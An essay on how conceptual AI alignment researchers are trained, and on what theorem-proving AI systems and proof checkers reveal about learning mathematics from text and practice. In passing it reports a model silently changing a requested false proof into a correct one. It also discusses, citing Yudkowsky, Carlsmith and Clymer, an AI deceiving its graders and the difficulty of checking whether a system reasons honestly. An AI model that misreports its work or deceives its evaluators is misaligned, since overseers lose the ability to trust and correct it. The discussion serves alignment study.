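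Another exercise asks for a family of functions that varies continuously but has no continuous choice of fixed point. One solution shifts every point of the interval from 0 to 1 to the right, stopping at 1, then gradually reduces the shift to zero and reverses it. The only fixed point is 1 while the shift is to the right and 0 once it is to the left, so the choice has to jump. The reader has to invent a small example and check whether it works, which is closer to what Gillen and Barnett did with their model of an agent.

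Garrabrant suggested working through the exercises alone or in a local group. People who had attended MIRI's summer programme tested them, and readers posted solutions online and found mistakes in each other's proofs. One reader, already a decent programmer, said that within a year he could get through the logical induction paper. MIRI recommended the exercises as a place to start developing intuitions for its problems. Soares had likewise learned the background mathematics from books. But the exercises don't teach how Garrabrant came to think of probabilities as prices.

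### Turning an intuition into a conjecture

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, tried to teach more of the research process to newcomers at MATS in the summer of 2022. In *MATS Models* he describes putting them into teams of three. The theorist developed ideas and did the mathematics, and the experimentalist wrote code and tested ideas on real systems. The third member, whom Wentworth called a "distillitator" (distiller plus facilitator), helped the others explain their ideas and wrote up the results. Members could do each other's work, but each had to make sure their own part got done.

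The facilitator's role came from a claim Wentworth attributed to Soares, that at most two people can work on turning a vague idea into mathematics, and that the second should only help. The facilitator asks for examples and restates the idea in her own words. She doesn't suggest solutions, because a vague idea is fragile and she might replace it with one of her own.

The exercise for practising this begins with a concrete story. Someone planning a party wants ten people in one room on one night, when they could be doing a huge number of other things, so she has to send them all the same time and place. The general claim is that a system can bring about an unlikely outcome only if its actions fit together. The pair then asks what sort of mathematical object each part of the claim is, and tries to state the claim formally. Finally, they check which details can vary. The party could be on another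 night as long as all ten invitations change together, so a formal statement that works for only one night is too narrow.

In another exercise, participants read the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and paused after every sentence to sketch a concrete example. A partner was supposed to complain whenever the example was too vague, but Wentworth found that nearly everyone complained too little. He took the idea from the physicist Richard Feynman, who built up an example in his head while mathematicians listed the conditions of a theorem, and objected if the theorem was false for his example. Kwa said this was the skill he had improved at most with Soares, and Gillen thought more practice at it would have helped.

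Some of the exercises worked better than others without Wentworth. Participants who estimated how long a computer program would take to run could check their estimates by running it. When they had to design quick experiments, he wanted them to find a revealing way to look at a system rather than test one hypothesis, and he often had to tell them whether they had succeeded. He thought this exercise still needed work before others could use it.

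Wentworth reported that people found the exercises valuable after doing each one once. He had "no idea" how often they should repeat them, or whether the exercises produced lasting skills. The training took three weeks of a three-month programme, and he thought it would take about a year to produce researchers with skills like his. Much of the extra time would go on mathematics and on trying to solve famous open problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several, including the Collatz conjecture. He expected people to fail, but to learn to look early for signs that they were on the wrong track. Schoolwork gives little practice at this. The high school students Schoenfeld surveyed would, on average, decide that a problem was impossible after 12 minutes.

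### Practice on puzzles with known answers

Raymond Arnold, who interviewed Kwa under the name Raemon, has tried to train people to solve confusing problems by giving them ones with answers they can check. In 2023 he began using puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book that needs little mathematics. In a typical puzzle of this kind, the task is to work out what happens to the water level in a pond when someone in a boat throws a heavy rock overboard. The level falls, because a rock in the boat displaces its weight in water and a sunken one displaces only its volume. In Arnold's version, people work until they are very confident, write down how confident they are, and then look up the answer. Afterwards they consider how they could have found it sooner.

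He also used *Baba Is You*, a video game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. He asked people to write a complete plan for a level before making a move, and to estimate how likely it was to work. If the plan failed, they could see which of their assumptions was wrong.

These exercises give people the prompt feedback that Soares's team lacked and practice in the monitoring that Schoenfeld taught. Research on mathematics teaching gives some reason to doubt that the skill carries over to alignment theory. Heuristics often failed to transfer to new areas, and Lester, Garofalo and Kroll, who taught seventh graders to monitor their own work, concluded that such teaching works best within a particular subject. A physics puzzle also comes with a clear question, whereas an alignment theorist may not know what to ask.

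### Fellowships and the Alignment Project

Several newer programmes rely mainly on personal contact. PIBBSS began a summer fellowship in 2022 that pairs researchers from fields such as physics, biology and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. Dovetail, a small research group led by Alex Altair, supervises fellows on mathematical questions in agent foundations, such as whether something that reliably behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. Iliad started in 2024 with a five-day conference in Berkeley for more than 100 people interested in the mathematics of alignment, who organised some of the sessions themselves. Participants can learn much of the mathematics from books and papers beforehand, but mentors and colleagues can tell them which questions seem worth asking and why an idea might fail.

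The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies much more on text. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, funds outside researchers and publishes problems for them to work on. *Learning Theory* covers one group of these problems. For each topic, it summarises the problem, explains why it matters for safety, lists questions that researchers are already studying and others on which AISI knows of no earlier work, and suggests what to read. MIRI's research guide had a similar purpose, but sent readers to forum posts that assumed a lot of shared context.

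Some of AISI's questions are ready for a mathematician to start on. For example, some proposed ways of supervising AI systems would guarantee honest answers in all but a small fraction of cases, and AISI asks whether it is possible to limit what a system can do in the remaining cases. Other questions leave more of the conceptual work to the researcher. AISI suggests that adding consistent rules to a debate between AI systems might rule out false arguments faster than true ones, and asks researchers to state this hypothesis formally and test it. To do so, a researcher has to choose a measure of how much room the rules leave for false arguments, and a bad choice could make the result useless.

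If outside mathematicians solve these problems, that will show that a text can convey a problem and its motivation to people who have never worked with the text's authors, but not that the text taught them to do research, since they already knew how.

The results of the fellowships are just as hard to interpret, because programmes usually admit people who already seem good at the work. Suppose one takes ten of 100 applicants, and six of the ten go on to publish good theoretical papers. If the organisers judge ability well, five of the six might have done so anyway. Wentworth's participants had also been selected from applicants, and people who finish 30 exercises on fixed points have shown unusual interest in the subject before anyone measures what they learned. Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment avoided this problem by assigning students at random, but it had only seven of them.

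A fellowship could do something similar by using a lottery to choose among applicants it can't decide between. A year later, it could give everyone in the lottery the same stated problem, or a model with a known flaw like the one Barnett found, and have the answers marked by someone who doesn't know who was admitted. Counting how many people later got jobs would be less useful, because mentors help their fellows get them.

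### Finding the problem

People doing an exercise are normally given the problem. Schoenfeld listed this as one of the limits of his own research. His students worked briefly on problems he had chosen, while outside the laboratory people often have to discover the problem and may change it as they work. AISI's researchers also choose the problems before an outsider sees them. Even Wentworth's exercise on conjectures is for someone who already has an intuition worth making precise. Kwa got stuck earlier, when he had to find two intuitions in tension.

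The closest thing to training in this was an exercise Wentworth called the game tree of alignment. About 15 participants listed strategies for aligning AI, then ways each could fail, then repairs, and then ways the repairs could fail. Once the list became unmanageable, they were supposed to look for difficulties that kept coming up. Many complained about the chaos. Wentworth believed most newcomers spent years on dead ends, and he hoped the exercise would save them from this.

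His evidence was that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had arrived at essentially the same problem by different routes. The problem, ontology identification, is how to locate the things people care about within an AI system's own model of the world. Gillen ran into a version of it when his agent's goal lost its meaning after the agent changed its model. According to *MATS Models*, Christiano reached it within months of adopting a method much like the game tree, after years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends. But those years may have prepared him to see the problem, and the three researchers read each other's work. Their agreement also doesn't show that solving ontology identification would make AI systems safe.

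Teachers could get better feedback on students' work by using problems from the past. For example, they could describe what people knew about communication before Claude Shannon defined information in 1948, and ask students who haven't met his definition to propose one. The students could then check whether theirs serves the same purposes as Shannon's. Wentworth had participants study one of several famous papers, including Shannon's, but he asked them to take notes on the writing. Practice with past problems would still require cases in which somebody had already found a good definition, so students would know from the start that there was one to find.

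## What AI systems that prove theorems show about intuition

Someone who learns mathematics from books usually has teachers and classmates too, so it is hard to tell what the books alone taught her. AI systems that prove theorems make it easier to see what written mathematics alone can teach. They learn from a huge amount of published mathematics but have never spent years working beside a mathematician, as an apprentice does. If finding proofs required knowledge that people can get only from each other, these systems should be bad at it.

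### Yudkowsky's claim about words

Yudkowsky made a related claim in item 32 of *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that words only trace our real thoughts, and that the thinking beneath them is not exposed for a machine to imitate and "can't be put in any dataset". He concluded that it is "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely by imitation of human words or anything else that people can read.

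Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". To predict the next line of a proof, a system could repeat whatever phrase usually comes next, or it could work out what the mathematician was trying to do. Yudkowsky thought a system doing the second would no longer really be imitating. Tao did something similar as a young man, when he worked out from Bourgain's papers how Bourgain thought.

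This exception makes the claim hard to refute. If a system trained only on text became very good at mathematics, Yudkowsky could say that it must have figured out the humans, and nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to check.

He also did not think machines need people's unspoken knowledge to overtake them. The first item on his list is about AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about Go after a day or so of playing against itself, without seeing any human games. His claim about words concerns what a system can learn by imitation alone, so a system that also learns by trial and error is not a counterexample.

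### What the systems have proved

Early claims deserved some suspicion. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had found existing solutions.

AI systems quickly improved on problems with known answers. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, and consists of research-level problems. The best system scored about 5% on it in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The scores are not strictly comparable because the earlier one is for the original 50 problems and the later one is for a corrected set of 43, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

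Open problems were harder. Epoch also has a set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems, and one model solved two of them within the fixed budget.

OpenAI then tried a much larger collection of problems, roughly 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed the model had fully solved 63% of the 372, about 230 problems, and had solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for new mathematics.

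Much of the release was unchecked when it appeared. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, about a third. The repository's own figure was about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones (*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, Infobae, 2026).

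One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region along the edge of the strip that narrows with height. The proof comes with Lean code, and Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended claim.

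That result was out of date about six weeks later, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November. He had produced it in Lean with the company's model Claude. The code ran to 17 million lines, and his colleagues soon cut it to about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version with several programs and found no errors, and that Sutherland's independent checks were also favourable. Rubinstein is writing an explanation for human readers, with help from AI systems. A version dated 22 November was 265 pages long and incomplete.

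### Is it intuition or patience?

One can accept these proofs and still deny that the systems have anything like a mathematician's intuition. Scientific American took this view of a result Astra produced in August 2026. The main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and the magazine credited the model with superhuman patience in fitting pieces together rather than a profound leap. A co-author of the 2019 paper, however, called the result creative as well as elementary.

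The physicist Edward Witten said something similar about a later proof. In October OpenAI announced that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Witten said that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The second half of the problem, on the particles' masses, has no such starting point, and he guessed that a solution was "pretty far off".

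But patience can't be the whole explanation. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10²⁰ routes to try. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that OpenAI's average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 1 million to 20 million tokens, or pieces of words. With that many tokens, a system can try only a tiny fraction of the routes, so it needs some way to tell which ones are promising. Polanyi similarly argued that human problem solvers would get nowhere by guessing at random.

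The budget is OpenAI's own figure. The company also said that it produced nearly every paper by giving one agent a single prompt. Sutherland said that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If the company made many more attempts than it reported, the systems may rely more on search and less on judgement.

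Mathematicians use "intuition" not only for finding proofs but also for judging which problems are worth solving, and there is much less evidence that the systems can do the latter. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Yang–Mills problem long before any machine worked on them. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with some of the questions in OpenAI's October release. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, a system that proposes thousands of questions will propose some good ones by chance, and OpenAI has not released the problems that its model failed to solve.

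The systems have also been bad at helping people see why a result is true, which Thurston thought was the point of mathematics. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of the October proofs simplified his own research, but Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) quotes him as saying he still didn't know whether anyone understood it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A group of Fields medallists had warned in September that using AI in this way could disrupt how mathematicians pass ideas on to each other. If the systems do have tacit skill, reading their papers is not yet a good way to acquire it.

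### Text, practice and contact

It would be a mistake to conclude from these results that reading is enough. The systems also practise far more than any person could.

An early version of the method is easy to follow. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model to prove competition problems in Lean, as it explained in OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022). Training went round a loop:

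1. The model tried to prove a collection of formal statements.
2. Lean checked each attempt.
3. The developers added the successful proofs to the training data.
4. The retrained model tried again, and could now prove some harder statements.

The loop works even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, because a million attempts still give it a thousand new proofs to learn from. A student would probably give up after failing 999 times in a row, and her teacher would not mark every attempt.

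Developers have since trained much more capable models on automatically graded tasks, so the models' success is not evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about imitation. AlphaZero learned Go entirely from games it could score, and the mathematical systems were trained on both automatically graded problems and a vast amount of text.

| Source of skill | A doctoral student in mathematics | An AI system that proves theorems | A newcomer to conceptual alignment research |
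|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The books and papers she has time to read | Far more than anyone could read | Papers and forum posts that often leave out the motivation |
| Practice | The problems she can attempt in several years | Very many attempts, most of them graded automatically | Attempts that nobody can grade reliably |
| Contact | A supervisor and colleagues | Little or none | A few experienced researchers, if they have time |

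The results count against the view that a learner needs personal contact to become good at finding proofs. A system can either recover from papers whatever unwritten knowledge mathematicians have about this, or find a substitute by practising. However, developers may have paid mathematicians to write problems and correct answers, which would be a limited form of personal contact. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also accused OpenAI of getting access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the accusation were true, the Navier–Stokes proof would be poor evidence of what a system can learn from published work.

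These systems don't show that the skill can be put into words. Nobody can read a trained model's weights and extract a set of rules for finding proofs, but a developer can duplicate the skill by copying the weights. So the skill may be tacit in Polanyi's sense and still pass from one machine to another in minutes, whereas people can't copy a skill this way.

Contact with a supervisor may still be very valuable to human students because they get so little practice, even though it isn't strictly necessary for acquiring the skill. A supervisor who explains why an approach won't work may save a student months, whereas a system that can make a million attempts has less need of the advice.

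### What a proof checker can and cannot judge

Without a proof checker, mathematicians have to grade the proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems set by specialists, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that without expert review it was hard to tell whether the answers were correct. Expert review is slow and expensive, and a well-written argument can fool the reviewers.

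Translating a proof into Lean is much faster now that AI systems can do it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed about 130,000 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper; OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Lean then checks every step of the translated proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

However, a proof in Lean may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked Astra to write in Lean a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. Astra silently used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a correct proof. Someone who saw only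 that Lean accepted the code might have believed the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function in terms of the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker, because it needs the first *m* + 5, and its proof is different. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code does not verify it. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

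This hardly matters to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but those who hope to learn from the paper may spend weeks on an argument that nobody has checked.

A proof checker also can't tell whether a formal statement means what people wanted it to mean, so people have to read the statement and decide. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the danger as a theorem that is true but off target. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way, with software verifying solutions and new problems going through careful review. When OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof, five outside physicists spent about two weeks assessing it. They said they were satisfied that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

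The physicists could do this because the problem had an official statement, which Witten had helped to write. Conceptual alignment researchers often have to produce the statement themselves. For example, Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. Suppose a researcher leaves out the second condition and defines a safe agent as one that never resists its off switch. An agent that presses the switch as soon as it starts up meets this definition. A person can see at once that this isn't what the researcher wanted, but Lean would accept a proof that the agent meets the definition, because it has no information about what the definition was meant to capture.

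### Research that nobody can grade

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) treats the difficulty of grading the work as one of the main obstacles to handing alignment research to AI systems. People can test empirical claims with experiments and mathematical claims with proofs, but in conceptual research they mostly have to judge arguments, and experienced researchers disagree about which arguments are good. Carlsmith describes two ways to deal with this: people can examine the work itself, perhaps with other AI systems helping them find mistakes, or they can examine the process that produced it and ask whether the system reasons honestly.

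A panel of experts could score the system's ideas in place of a proof checker, but training would then reward whatever the experts like. Yudkowsky argued in the list on MIRI's website that a system can also get a high score by deceiving the people who grade it. Training could go wrong even without deception. If Soares had graded a model's proposals, the model might only have learned to predict his objections, as Barnett partly did, and the field has no agreed standard for distinguishing that from learning to make good proposals.

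Josh Clymer addresses the problem in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Roughly, he suggests that developers can train a system on questions whose answers people can judge, aiming for careful, honest reasoning that carries over to questions whose answers they can't. For instance, a system might practise predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Someone then runs the experiments, and the system gets feedback on whether its predictions were right.

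This would give a system the practice that conceptual research lacks, but it would help only if the skill carries over to that research. Pólya's strategies often failed to carry over to new problems for students. AI systems may transfer skills better, since the same model can now prove theorems in algebra, geometry and probability. But those areas all have proofs, and a system that predicts experiments well could still be poor at noticing that a definition is unhelpful.

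Some evidence comes from work that lies between proving theorems and conceptual research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected both. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

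We would expect this pattern if systems become good at whatever they can practise with a clear grade. A grader can check whether code runs, but has to use judgement to decide whether an experiment answers an interesting question. However, there were only two papers, the judges had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, and more capable models have come out since. The research was also empirical, so the case studies provide little direct evidence about agent foundations.

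Some conceptual work may be easier to grade than it looks. Leech and colleagues report that the model resolved 78 of OpenAI's 372 problems by finding a counterexample. A researcher who proposes a definition of a safe agent could likewise ask a system for the strangest thing that satisfies it. Lean can confirm that the example fits the definition, and the researcher can often see for herself that it isn't what she meant, as with the agent that switches itself off. She would then have, in an afternoon, the kind of objection that Gillen got from Barnett. The system would also get graded practice at finding flaws in definitions, though not at thinking of good ones, because a definition can pass every such test and still be useless.
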